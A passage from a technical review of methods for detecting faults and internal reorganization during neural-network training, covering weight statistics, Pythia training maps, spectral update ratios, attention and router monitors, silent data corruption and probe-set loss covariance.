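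Still, outsiders could find out whether the weights changed. The team has released 68 checkpoints of the 3.7B model and its training logs. If the checkpoint from step 20,000 is among them, anyone could compute its norms and singular values and compare them with those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

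## The case for charting general weight statistics

A model's outputs depend only on its input, its software and its weights. If the same software and input produce a different answer at step 50,000 than at step 40,000, some of the weights must have changed. Supporters of general weight statistics therefore reason that internal reorganization, meaning a lasting change in how a network computes its outputs, has to be in the weights even if the average loss barely moves. A small panel of statistics that take little compute to calculate from the weights might reveal changes that benchmarks miss because nobody thought to test for them.

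The weak step in this argument is the inference that a change in the weights will show up in the statistics. Many weights can change while their norm stays the same, and ordinary training changes nearly every weight at every step. A useful statistic has to change more during a reorganization than in normal training. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who trained the same model many times with different seeds and looked for what distinguished the unusual runs.

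### Fourteen statistics and a map of training

Researchers had already found individual measures by hand that track sudden improvement on particular tasks. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead computed 14 generic statistics for every checkpoint and used an algorithm to search them for structure. Nine describe how the weights are spread out: the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm, the ratio of the two, and the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases (constants that a layer adds to its output). The other five reflect what a layer does to its input: the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), the largest singular value, the ratio of these two, and the mean and variance of the singular values.

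The algorithm fits a hidden Markov model, which treats a training run as a series of moves between a few states that can't be observed directly. Each state has typical values for the 14 statistics and a probability of moving to each other state. The algorithm chooses the values and probabilities that best account for the recorded runs. The fitted model then assigns every checkpoint to a state, and the moves between these states form what Hu and colleagues call a training map. Unlike a control chart, which has one normal range, a training map has several and shows the order in which runs normally pass through them.

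Hu and colleagues trained 40 runs with different seeds on each of four tasks. In one task, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from 30% of all possible sums. It first memorized those sums and only later got the others right, thousands of passes through the data sooner in some runs than in others. The runs took different paths soon after memorization. On the path that generalized fastest, the L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations from one state to the next. On slower paths it fell by 0.59 or 2.08, so a chart for this task would need limits on both sides of the expected fall. These standard deviations differ from those of a control chart because Hu and colleagues measured them over the course of a run, so they include the normal trend.

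The share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variance in how long it took to generalize. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a slow run necessarily spends longer in the early states. Hu and colleagues also point out that they weren't forecasting.

Hu and colleagues got better evidence by changing the training setup. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed a single path, but the map forked when the researchers removed two components that stabilize training. Runs on one branch reached the target accuracy after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the other took about 7,300. In the addition task, the forks disappeared when the researchers added a stabilizing component and used smaller batches. So forks in the map reflect something real about training, at least when the instability is large enough to slow learning.

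The result closest to what weight monitoring is meant to find comes from five runs of BERT, an early language model. The average weight moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three, before all five converged to about the same value. The training loss fell at roughly the same rate in every run. BERT runs with different seeds are known to differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the two paths were related to those differences, so the split may have been harmless.

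### Fifty Pythia runs

Hu and colleagues expected that training a very large model with many seeds would be too expensive, and suggested testing whether a map from small models also works for larger ones. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this with the Pythia language models in *PolyPythias*. They added 45 runs to the existing five, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart.

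Using the same kind of statistics and five states, they found that 48 of the 50 runs passed through the states in order without going back. The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. Both entered the third state too early and never made the usual move to the fourth, in which the norm and the variance of the weights decrease. Instead, both runs jumped to the fifth state as their largest singular values and the variance of their singular values rose. The runs then fell back to earlier states, and both the variance of their singular values and their test scores dropped sharply.

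Van der Wal and colleagues report that the two runs departed from the others long before their scores fell, but they don't give the lead time in steps. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, and the paper compares the timing of the departure with the test scores, not with the spikes. Charting the weights may therefore have given no earlier warning than plotting the loss. The model also assigned the states using all the checkpoints, including later ones that a live monitor would not have had.

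Van der Wal and colleagues tested whether a map fitted on small models could be used for a large one. They fitted the hidden Markov model on runs of one size and used it to assign states to the 410-million-parameter checkpoints. They then counted each large run's checkpoints in each state and fitted a linear regression from these counts to the run's final score, averaged over four benchmarks. For comparison, they also used each size's map to explain the scores of runs of that size.

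| Runs used to fit the states | Variance explained in the 410M scores | Variance explained in the scores of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 18% | 75% |
| 31M | 97% | 64% |
| 70M | 97% | 41% |
| 160M | 96% | 3% |
| 410M | 99% | 99% |

The figures of 96% and 97% are impressive because the states come from much smaller models. However, the regression was fitted to the ten large runs themselves, so the figures don't measure how well it would predict new runs. In the published results for the 31M map, the values for the ten runs add up to zero, as fitted scores would. Two runs dominate the fit. The values are −2.78 for seed 4, −0.56 for seed 3, and between 0.31 and 0.52 for the other eight. On these numbers, a regression given only which runs were seeds 3 and 4 would explain more than 95% of the variance.

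The last column shows the results without such outliers. The five counts always add up to 154, so the regression has four free predictors for ten runs. Four meaningless predictors would explain 44% of the variance on average, and the figures for the four smaller sizes average 46%. The maps identify runs that go badly wrong, but there is no evidence that they rank the normal ones.

Two further limits matter for live monitoring. Van der Wal and colleagues hoped to predict the final score early enough to stop a bad run, but predictions from partial runs failed until about step 120,000, when 84% of the computation was already done. They also standardized the statistics across ten seeds, and a team training one large model has no other seeds to compare it with. A team that had ten runs would need to leave the monitored run out of the mean and standard deviation. Otherwise its value could never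 be more than three standard deviations from the mean, and a chart with three-sigma limits would never raise an alarm.

The timing of the states also varies more across seeds in the largest model. At 160 million parameters, the move to the fourth state came at step 61,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,500 steps. At 410 million, it came at step 73,000 on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 21,000 steps even after van der Wal and colleagues left out the two outliers, so an alarm for a late transition at that size would need very wide limits.

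Runs with matching maps look nearly the same on the panel but still answer many questions differently. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, models of the same size but different seeds agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What an average over matrices can miss

Most statistics in the panel combine all the matrices of a network into one number. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 24 layers with four large matrices each. If the norm of one matrix rises by 50% and the others stay the same, the average norm over 96 matrices of similar size rises by only about 0.5%. Charting every matrix separately avoids this dilution but requires many more charts, which creates more opportunities for false alarms.

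In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted a curve to the absolute values of the weights in individual matrices from 12 released model versions, leaving out the smallest and largest 10% in each matrix. One parameter describes the scale of the weights and the other the shape of their distribution. For random initial weights, the shape parameter is about 1.20. After training, its median for the feed-forward matrices was still between 1.186 and 1.204 in all 12 versions.

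In the Pythia models, for which Ding could compare the start and end of training, those matrices had moved far from their initial values and changed direction substantially. A chart of the shape parameter would have stayed almost flat through nearly all of the models' learning. Query and key matrices did depart from the initial shape, so the same statistic can be informative for one part of a layer and nearly uninformative for another.

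The study also has a small success for the general approach, in which a general statistic led Ding to a specific structure. Unusual shape values in the early feed-forward layers of a Qwen model led to a second group of very small weights. In one block, many of these weights belonged to channels that training had suppressed as a whole, which Ding could then check in the raw weights. But the model had already finished training, and Ding does not present the shape as a predictor of performance.

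### Statistics of recent updates

A weight matrix is the sum of its initial values and every change since then. Late in a run, the last few hundred steps are a small part of that sum, so a new kind of change may take a long time to affect the matrix's norm or spectrum. Charting recent updates instead excludes everything accumulated before them. The next section compares the two approaches in an experiment with an injected fault.

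Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, developed a statistic of this kind for small language models:

1. Every 200 steps, subtract the previous checkpoint from the current one. The result is a weight update, ΔW, written as one long list for the whole model.
2. Take ten consecutive updates and compute the inner product of every pair, which gives a table of ten by ten numbers.
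3. Take the square roots of the table's eigenvalues. These are the singular values of the matrix that has the ten updates as its rows.
4. Divide each singular value by the next smaller one and follow these ratios over time.

If the ten updates all pointed the same way, one singular value would be large and the other nine would be zero. If the updates were all perpendicular and equal in length, the ten values would be equal. Real updates are in between, with two or three directions standing out. Xu calls the boundary between these directions and the rest the spectral edge.

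The method needs little storage because a team can replace the full update at each checkpoint with about 100 numbers, each the inner product of the update with a fixed random vector. In the larger of Xu's two models, with 124 million parameters, this changed the ratio by 5.7% on average. But the ratio averaged only about 1.08 and peaked at about 1.13, so an error of that size could hide the changes a chart is meant to detect.

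In a model with 51 million parameters, the ratio of the second to the third singular value rose, levelled off and collapsed in all four seeds. The collapse came at step 7,500 of 10,000, give or take 300. A pattern that regular could serve as a baseline. But the loss on held-out text levelled off within one checkpoint of the collapse, so the ratio gave little or no extra warning.

For the 124-million-parameter model, Xu changed the training data at step 17,800 and applied a CUSUM to the ratio of the third to the fourth singular value. The CUSUM located the change at step 18,200, two checkpoints late. This shows that a control-chart method can run on an update statistic, but Xu gives no false alarm rate. The learning-rate schedule and the hardware changed at the same point too, so the alarm can't be attributed to the data alone. Anyone watching the loss on held-out text would have noticed the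 change sooner, because that loss dropped from 3.291 to 3.162 between the last checkpoint before the switch and the first one after it.

Whether the ratio moves before or after the loss depends on the window length. With windows of 10 updates, the loss moved first in both models. With windows of 20 updates in the smaller model and 30 in the larger, the ratio moved one or two checkpoints before the loss. Because the order depends on this setting, a lead is weak evidence of early warning unless the researcher fixes the window length beforehand. Xu's longer study, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), reports that in the smaller model the loss moved about five window positions before the statistic when the statistic was the largest ratio at each moment.

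A simpler statistic, the length of the average update, did about as well as the spectral ratio. It was more closely correlated with the loss in two of the four seeds and less closely in the other two. However, Xu removed the part of the ratio that the loss could explain and found that the remainder still helped to predict later loss, with a p-value of 0.018 for windows of ten. There were only about 50 checkpoints, and Xu advises caution with the p-values. Xu concedes that for the 124-million-parameter model the ratio has no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly.

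The claimed advantage is in grokking, where a model memorizes its training examples long before it generalizes. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports a steep fall in the gap between the second and third singular values in all 12 runs that grokked and in only one of 24 controls. But 18 of the controls had no weight decay, and that difference alone changes the updates. The other six had the same weight decay as the grokking runs, so they are a fairer comparison, and one of them showed the fall. The size of the fall also depends on values measured after the model generalized, so the result shows a way to recognize generalization but doesn't test whether the fall gives advance warning.

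### How small a change can a singular value show?

Random matrix theory sets a limit that applies before any question of training arises. Suppose a matrix with m rows and n columns contains only noise: independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, its largest singular value is close to

s(√m + √n)

Now add a planted direction, a matrix θuvᵀ in which u and v have length 1. It turns one input direction, v, into one output direction, u, with strength θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved for large matrices that such an addition moves the largest singular value if and only if its strength exceeds a critical threshold. For independent noise, the largest singular value above the threshold is

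√( (θ² + s²m)(θ² + s²n) ) / θ

The threshold follows from this formula. Its square is θ² + s²(m + n) + s⁴mn/θ². As θ decreases, the first term shrinks and the last one grows, and the sum is smallest where the two are equal, at

θ = s(mn)^(1/4)

At that strength, the square of the largest singular value is s²(m + n + 2√(mn)), or s²(√m + √n)², the same as for noise alone. A planted direction raises the largest singular value above this level only when it is stronger than that.

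For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with s = 0.01, noise alone gives a largest singular value of 0.01 × (31.6 + 31.6), or 0.632. The threshold is 0.01 × 31.6, or 0.316.

| Strength of the planted direction | Largest singular value | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 | 10.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 10.002 |
| 0.316 | 0.632 | 10.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.650 | 10.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 10.012 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 10.050 |

The norm has no threshold, but a planted direction changes it very little. For normally distributed noise, the norm's standard deviation across random matrices is about 0.007, and a planted direction of strength 0.4 raises it by little more than that. The same direction raises the largest singular value by 0.018, about seven times its standard deviation of 0.0025. This is a good reason to include singular values in the panel, although neither statistic is much use when the direction is below the singular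 value's threshold.

*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same threshold to weight matrices during training. In its simplest model, a random matrix learns a target made of one planted direction of strength 1. Each step moves the matrix a fixed fraction of the remaining way to the target, which shrinks the random part by the same fraction. With the matrix in the example and a fraction of 1%, the learned direction emerges at step 28, when the matrix is about a quarter of the way to the target. Until then, the largest singular value keeps falling as the noise shrinks, even though the model improves at every step.

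Real weight updates have structure that pure noise lacks. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens of the outer product of an error vector and an input vector, so its entries are correlated and a few directions can dominate. AdamW's running average of past gradients makes successive updates correlated, its division by √v gives different weights different amounts of noise, and weight decay subtracts a small multiple of the matrix. A trained matrix also already has many strong directions, so a new direction can exceed the threshold and still leave the largest singular value almost unchanged because an older direction is stronger.

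The noise model fits Xu's measurements badly. If the weaker directions in a window of ten updates were independent noise, the relative spread of their eigenvalues would be about 0.001, but in one window of the smaller model it was 0.69. Control limits calculated from the noise formula would therefore produce alarms almost constantly, so a team would have to estimate the limits from actual runs.

It isn't settled whether those weaker directions are noise or signal. Xu first describes them as noise that the optimizer has distorted. In a longer study, Xu calls them weaker signals because even the smallest singular value was at least eight times the threshold, and typically more than 50 times. That comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because the threshold applies to the strength of a planted direction, while an observed singular value also includes noise. Ten updates of pure noise, with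 163 million entries each, would have singular values about 65 times the threshold Xu uses.

The limit also applies only when the engineer doesn't know u and v in advance. An engineer who knows them can measure the planted direction directly by computing uᵀWv, which equals θ plus noise with a standard deviation of s, or 0.01 in the example. A change of strength 0.2 doesn't move the largest singular value, but it would put uᵀWv 20 standard deviations from zero.

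## The case for monitors built for known faults

Engineers can't know in advance the exact directions in which a fault will change a matrix, but for some faults they understand the cause well enough to predict the general shape of the change. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, propose building monitors from such predictions. Their procedure has three steps:

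1. Find the part of the training state in which the fault first leaves a lasting trace.
2. Derive from the fault's mechanism what shape that trace should have.
3. Look for the shape in a quantity that matches what the affected part of the network computes.

Their main example is a fault in FlashAttention, the software that most current models use for attention. An attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens. FlashAttention saves time and memory by working through the scores in small blocks and never storing the full table. But this means engineers have to modify the code or repeat the computation to find the largest score, a common warning sign. In low precision, the code makes rounding errors when it computes gradients, and Qiu and Yao showed in 2025 that these errors can lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. A gradient limit based on a moving average misses this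 kind of gradual failure because the limit moves with the gradients.

### Why a recent fault hardly shows in the weights

Write the weights at step t as the initial weights plus everything training has added, W = W₀ + E. A classical result, Weyl's inequality, limits how far each singular value can have moved:

| sᵢ(W) − sᵢ(W₀) | ≤ largest singular value of E ≤ L2 norm of E

Huang and colleagues conclude that as long as E is small compared with W₀, the initial weights dominate every statistic of the spectrum.

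The inequality alone is weaker than that. The 1,000 by 1,000 noise matrix in the previous section has an L2 norm of 10 but a largest singular value of 0.632. An E with a norm of 0.5 is only 5% as large as W₀, yet the inequality would allow the largest singular value to almost double.

The noise threshold for a planted direction is a stronger argument for monitors built for known faults. Suppose a fault adds a direction of strength 0.3 to this matrix over 500 steps, and ordinary training adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 over the same steps. In the full matrix, 0.3 is just below the threshold of 0.316, so the largest singular value stays at about 0.63. In the update ΔW, which contains only the last 500 steps, the same direction raises the largest singular value from 0.063 to 0.303.

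The next step is to predict the shape. In the attention fault, each token adds an error e · R to the gradient. Here e is a single number, the rounding error, and R is a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, built from the token's input and the keys it attends to. If the average of e · R is a matrix M, the errors of n tokens add up to

n · M + noise of order √n

Suppose the bias is a hundredth the size of the noise in a single term. After 10,000 terms, the accumulated bias and the accumulated noise are equal. After a million terms, the accumulated bias is ten times the accumulated noise. If the R matrices resemble each other, M has only a few large singular values. The update should then concentrate in a few directions, and its stable rank and effective rank should fall.

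The proof assumes the fluctuations around M are independent. It also adds up the raw errors and leaves out the optimizer, which rescales every entry of the gradient before it reaches the weights. So the theory predicts which way the statistic will move but can't provide control limits.

### The query-key product

The third step of the procedure takes account of how attention uses its weights. Apart from a constant factor, the score between two tokens with input vectors x and y is

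x W_q W_kᵀ yᵀ

where W_q and W_k are the query and key matrices. The scores depend only on the product F = W_q W_kᵀ. Doubling W_q and halving W_k changes both norms but none of the scores. (Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, and for those models F describes the scores only approximately.) Between two checkpoints, the product changes by

ΔF = ΔW_q W_kᵀ + W_q ΔW_kᵀ + ΔW_q ΔW_kᵀ

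The last term is usually tiny while the updates are small compared with the weights, so Huang and colleagues mostly report the sum of the first two. ΔF has as many rows and columns as the model is wide, but it has at most twice as many nonzero singular values as the width of one attention head, and these can be calculated exactly from a much smaller matrix. At a size of 4,000, this cut the time on one accelerator from 3.6 seconds to 0.12.

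### Attention faults in an 8-billion-parameter model

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. They trained one healthy run and three runs with a fault injected into the attention gradients. The fault kept only two, one or none of the binary digits after the leading 1 in two of the tensors involved. With none kept, 7.9 becomes 4. The fault is much cruder than the rounding in real low-precision code, which normally keeps seven of these digits.

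The table shows values from the run with the most severe fault at step 15,000, as a share of the healthy run's values. The updates cover 500 steps, and the effective rank uses squared singular values.

| Statistic | Full weights | Update ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 96% | 51% |
| Effective rank | 97% | 87% |
| Norm (mean over rows) | not reported | 104% |

At this point, the loss and the gradient norm were still falling, and the score on a benchmark of everyday reasoning was still rising. The loss did not start to rise until about 4,000 steps later, near step 19,000. In Xu's experiments, the norm of the update had been about as informative as its spectrum, but here the update norm was only 4% above normal while the stable rank had halved.

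Measuring the query-key product helped mainly with the milder faults. With one digit kept, the loss turned upward near step 36,000. At step 35,000, the effective rank of the query and key updates was 16.6% below the healthy run's, and that of the product's change was 25.8% below. With two digits kept, the gaps were 3.5% and 9.9%. Under the most severe fault, measuring the product had no clear advantage over measuring the query and key updates.

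How easy a deficit is to detect depends on both its size and how much the statistic varies between healthy runs. If the product's effective rank varied 1.6 times as much as the update's, the product would lose its advantage with one digit kept. Huang and colleagues report the spread across layers but not across random seeds.

Huang and colleagues also had a healthy twin run with the same settings, which a team training one large model doesn't have. The values in the table can't be calculated without the twin, whose own effective rank rose before it levelled off. The lead of 4,000 steps also depends on the twin. Huang and colleagues compared the update with the twin's but judged the loss by its own trend, and they don't report how far the two losses had separated by step 15,000. They didn't set an alarm limit or measure a false alarm rate. The experiment therefore confirms the predicted shape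 of the trace in a model of useful size, but it doesn't show that a control chart would have raised an alarm in time.

### Router entropy

The second monitor is for the router in a mixture-of-experts model. The router holds one weight vector per expert, and an expert's score for a token is the inner product of that vector with the token's vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the token goes to the experts with the highest probabilities. Some teams monitor the similarity between the router's weight vectors, since similar vectors might mean redundant experts.

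Huang and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Adding the same vector to every expert's weights adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, which doesn't change the softmax's output. If two experts have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. For a token with the vector (2, 1), the scores rise from 2 and 1 to 11 and 10, but the probabilities stay at 73% and 27%.

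They therefore monitor the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, averaged over tokens. It is 0 when one expert gets all the probability for each token, and ln 128, or 4.85, when all 128 experts get equal shares. In two released models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the average similarity between experts is 0.00 and 0.51 respectively, but the entropy is 94.4% of its maximum in both. Counting how many tokens each expert receives can't replace the entropy, because the counts can be perfectly even when each token's probability is all on one expert, as long as that expert varies between tokens.

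Router entropy isn't a weight statistic, because it depends on the tokens as well as the weights. But the model already computes the routing probabilities, so calculating their entropy takes little extra computation.

For this monitor, Huang and colleagues varied the training settings instead of injecting a fault. Without a penalty for uneven use of the experts, higher learning rates made the entropy fall earlier and further. With the penalty, it fell in several runs during the first 1,000 steps and then recovered, so an early dip is a poor reason for an alarm. It stayed low at the highest learning rate. They don't report how many steps passed between a fall in entropy and a visible failure. Low entropy can also be normal for some models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model that works, has an average entropy of about half the maximum, and its deepest layers rely on very few experts.

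Using both monitors helps locate a problem. Under the most severe attention fault, router entropy was within 0.6% of the healthy run's at step 15,000, while the effective rank of the query-key change was about 13% lower. Removing the penalty at two low learning rates changed router entropy by about 16% and the attention statistic by less than 2%. An unusual norm averaged over the whole model would not help an engineer locate the problem in this way.

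### Other instabilities with a known signature

The router counterexample assumes exact arithmetic. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* examines the same kind of shared shift in a model's output layer, where it can be harmful. AdamW slowly moves the average of the output vectors, which adds the same amount to the score of every possible next token. Around 300, BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent only even numbers. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, a shift of 300 makes the scores 302 and 301, and BF16 rounds 301 to 300. The gap between the scores doubles, which raises the first token's probability from 73% to 88%.

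In models with 28 million parameters, the scores grew in every run that used AdamW throughout, including those that stayed stable because their output layer used 32-bit numbers. A chart of the scores' size could therefore have raised alarms in healthy runs too. The runs with a 16-bit output layer eventually failed, after their rounding error had grown by orders of magnitude. The researchers measured this error by recomputing the scores in 32 bits and comparing the two versions, and the measurement separated the stable runs from the failing ones. However, the models were small and the learning rates were deliberately high.

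Loss spikes under Adam also have a precise signature. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* explains why v, the running average of squared gradients, shrinks before a spike. When the gradients become small, they add almost nothing to v, so each step multiplies v by approximately a constant, β₂. In the small transformer, β₂ was 0.999 and the measured factor was 0.999003.

Checking whether v is falling at exactly this rate would take far less computation than measuring curvature, but the paper doesn't report how often v falls like this without a spike. Many recent language models use a β₂ of about 0.95. At that value, v can halve in 14 steps, compared with 693 at 0.999, so any warning would probably be much shorter. That would fit K2-Horizon, where the gradient norm gave at most ten steps of warning.

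A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. One piece of software usually generates the answers and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch by taking the ratio of the two probabilities for every token in a step and computing the standard deviation of those ratios. The standard deviation would be zero if the probabilities always matched.

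In a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, this mismatch grew from 0.0142 to 0.0266. In an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, it only rose from 0.0106 to 0.0108 over the same number of steps. Dong and colleagues also made the mismatch grow by giving improbable tokens 20% more weight in the training objective, and larger distortions made it grow faster. As with the attention errors, the bias had to be consistent to have this effect. Random changes to the weights of individual tokens, with no average bias, didn't make the mismatch grow. However, the model's performance deteriorated as the mismatch grew, so it's unclear how much warning a chart would give.

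### Silent errors and copies that should match

Hardware can also compute a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists it among the faults whose source is hard to locate.

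Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same model on each faulty machine and a healthy one. They made the computation reproducible, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The errors came in bursts and changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its norm in a single step. Over many steps, the weights on the faulty machines drifted from those on the healthy machine, while the pre-training loss stayed similar. This drift is not necessarily harmful, since changing the random seed also leads to different weights and a similar loss. However, when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on the faulty machines, some runs had loss spikes, and in some cases the weights were ruined.

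A monitor for the harmful cases comes from Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. At every step, they compute R, the root mean square of the optimizer's update in whichever group of weights has the largest one. The monitor raises an alarm when

| Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁ | > 20 μ / √G

where μ is the average change in R during the opening phase of training and G is the latest rise in the gradient norm. Without a rise in the gradient norm, there is no alarm. Apart from G, this is a standard control chart for the difference between consecutive measurements, which normally has its limit at about 3.3 times the average difference.

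After an alarm, the software repeats the step. If a hardware fault caused the alarm, the result will probably be different the second time, while an unusual batch will give the same result. In models with 60 million parameters, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. Results for 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters were similar, and the monitor slowed training by about 1%. However, the injected faults were far more frequent than real ones, and the researchers switched them off during the repeated step.

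Altenbernd and colleagues saw no false alarms in healthy training. If that covers all 21 healthy runs of 10,000 steps, and the steps are roughly independent, the true false-alarm rate is probably below one per 70,000 steps. A run of 450,000 steps could still have about six false alarms, but each would require repeating only one step. Of the methods in this section, theirs is the closest to a working control chart on weight updates.

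Altenbernd and colleagues' method may miss some errors in the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions. They found that most of those faults had only brief effects, and they tested the full method only on faults in the gradient computation. But *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults on the query and key path of the forward pass caused lasting deviations. Its protection, which includes repeating that part of the computation, slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

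Software bugs can be just as hard to notice. While Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, a bug applied gradient clipping to certain small layers on only the first GPU. Each GPU in a group held a copy of these layers, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. Instead, they diverged for ten days before anyone noticed, while loss and accuracy looked normal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the bug in a small model. After 4,000 steps, merging the copies into one model raised the test loss by 4.7%.

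The TrainCheck tool infers rules from training programs that work correctly and checks them while another program runs. One rule is that certain copies of weights must be equal, so a difference of 0.00000001 in a single entry triggers an alarm. This avoids the hardest part of setting up a control chart, which is deciding what value to expect. Two copies of a layer should have exactly the same norm at step 50,000, even though nobody knows what that norm should be.

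TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real bugs within one step of their first effect. Detectors that used the loss, the accuracy and the gradient norm found two. False alarm rates were below 2% when Jiang and colleagues inferred TrainCheck's rules from five or six similar programs. When they inferred the rules from a single, quite different program, 52 of the 100 alarms in one test were genuine.

Exact comparison misses some faults. If a faulty GPU corrupts a gradient before the GPUs average their results, every copy receives the same wrong update and the copies still match. TrainCheck also stores only a fingerprint of each tensor and can't check values computed inside FlashAttention, so it isn't suited to the gradual rounding errors that Huang and colleagues studied. *TTrace* (2025) describes how to catch numerical differences by comparing a program's intermediate results with those of a trusted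 version before the real run starts, using a tolerance derived from a mathematical bound on rounding error.

### Faults that nobody has described

The main weakness of this approach is that people have to understand a fault before they can build a monitor for it. Huang and colleagues could look for a fall in the rank of the updates because Qiu and Yao had already worked out how the attention errors arise. A new kind of fault could leave all of these statistics unchanged.

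Huang and colleagues reply that each new component of a model will need its own monitor, and that their procedure is a template for deriving one. Until that monitor exists, though, the component is in use and nobody knows how it fails. TrainCheck handles this gap better because its rules describe correct training instead of particular faults. Jiang and colleagues used them to find six previously undiagnosed bugs. But engineers can write such rules only where they know what correct behaviour is. They know that two copies of a layer should match, but they have no comparable rule for how a healthy network should reorganize itself as it learns.

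## The case for watching behaviour and representations on chosen examples

Even without a rule for how a healthy network should reorganize itself, a team can check whether the model still does what it did before. It runs the model repeatedly during training on a fixed set of examples, called a probe set, and records the outputs, the loss on each example or the activity inside the network. People who favour this approach argue that the model's computation is what matters, and that the weights are only an indirect record of it. Rescaling the query and key matrices can change their norms without changing any attention score, so a weight chart could raise an alarm even though the model behaves exactly as before.

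Running benchmarks regularly is the simplest form of this monitoring. It revealed the temporary 28-point drop in the 3.7B K2-Horizon model's MMLU-Pro score, which did not show in the loss. But a benchmark score changes only once the ability has changed, so researchers have looked for earlier signs of change in measurements on fixed examples.

### Losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose one in a preprint on the early detection of phase transitions in deep learning, meaning relatively sudden changes in how a network solves its task. They reason that a new skill has to affect many examples at once, because otherwise the model has only memorized one of them. When the optimizer starts to move the weights in a direction that serves the skill, the losses on all those examples should begin to fluctuate together. This could happen before the average loss visibly falls. The method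 has five steps:

1. At regular intervals, compute the loss on each of N probe examples, without training on them.
2. Keep the most recent measurements in a sliding window.
3. Over the window, compute the covariance of every pair of examples. It is positive if the two losses tend to be high at the same time, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.
4. Compute the eigenvalues λ of the resulting N by N matrix. Each is the variance of one pattern of joint movement.
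5. Track the variance of the eigenvalues, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity, and the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², which is roughly the number of patterns that matter.

Suppose the loss on each of four probe examples has a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1. Their variance is 0, and the participation ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is still 1, so their variance is (2.7² + 3 × 0.9²) / 4 = 2.43, and the participation ratio is 16 / 13.72, or about 1.17.

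| Behaviour of the four losses | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio | Standard deviation of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| All rise and fall together | 2.43 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| Two rise when the other two fall | 2.43 | 1.17 | 0.16 |

The correlations in the last row are as strong as those in the second, but four of the six are negative. The average loss varies less than it did with independent losses because the movements cancel. An engineer who watched only the average would think the run had become more stable, but the covariance matrix shows that the model is improving on some examples while getting worse on others.

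The two summaries are closely related. If V is the variance of the eigenvalues and μ their mean, the participation ratio equals N / (1 + V/μ²). Unlike the spectral heat capacity, it therefore doesn't depend on the size of the fluctuations. If every loss in the second row fluctuated twice as widely, the eigenvalues would be four times as large and the spectral heat capacity would rise from 2.43 to 38.9, but the participation ratio would not change. A higher learning rate could have this effect, so someone watching only the spectral heat capacity could mistake noisier training for more coordinated training.

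The normal value of the spectral heat capacity also depends on the length of the window. With 1,000 probe examples and 50 measurements, at most 49 eigenvalues can be nonzero. Even if the losses are independent and normal with variance 1, the spectral heat capacity is then about 20 instead of 0, and the participation ratio is about 47 instead of 1,000. A team would have to keep the same probe set and window throughout the run, or recalculate the baseline whenever it changed either one.

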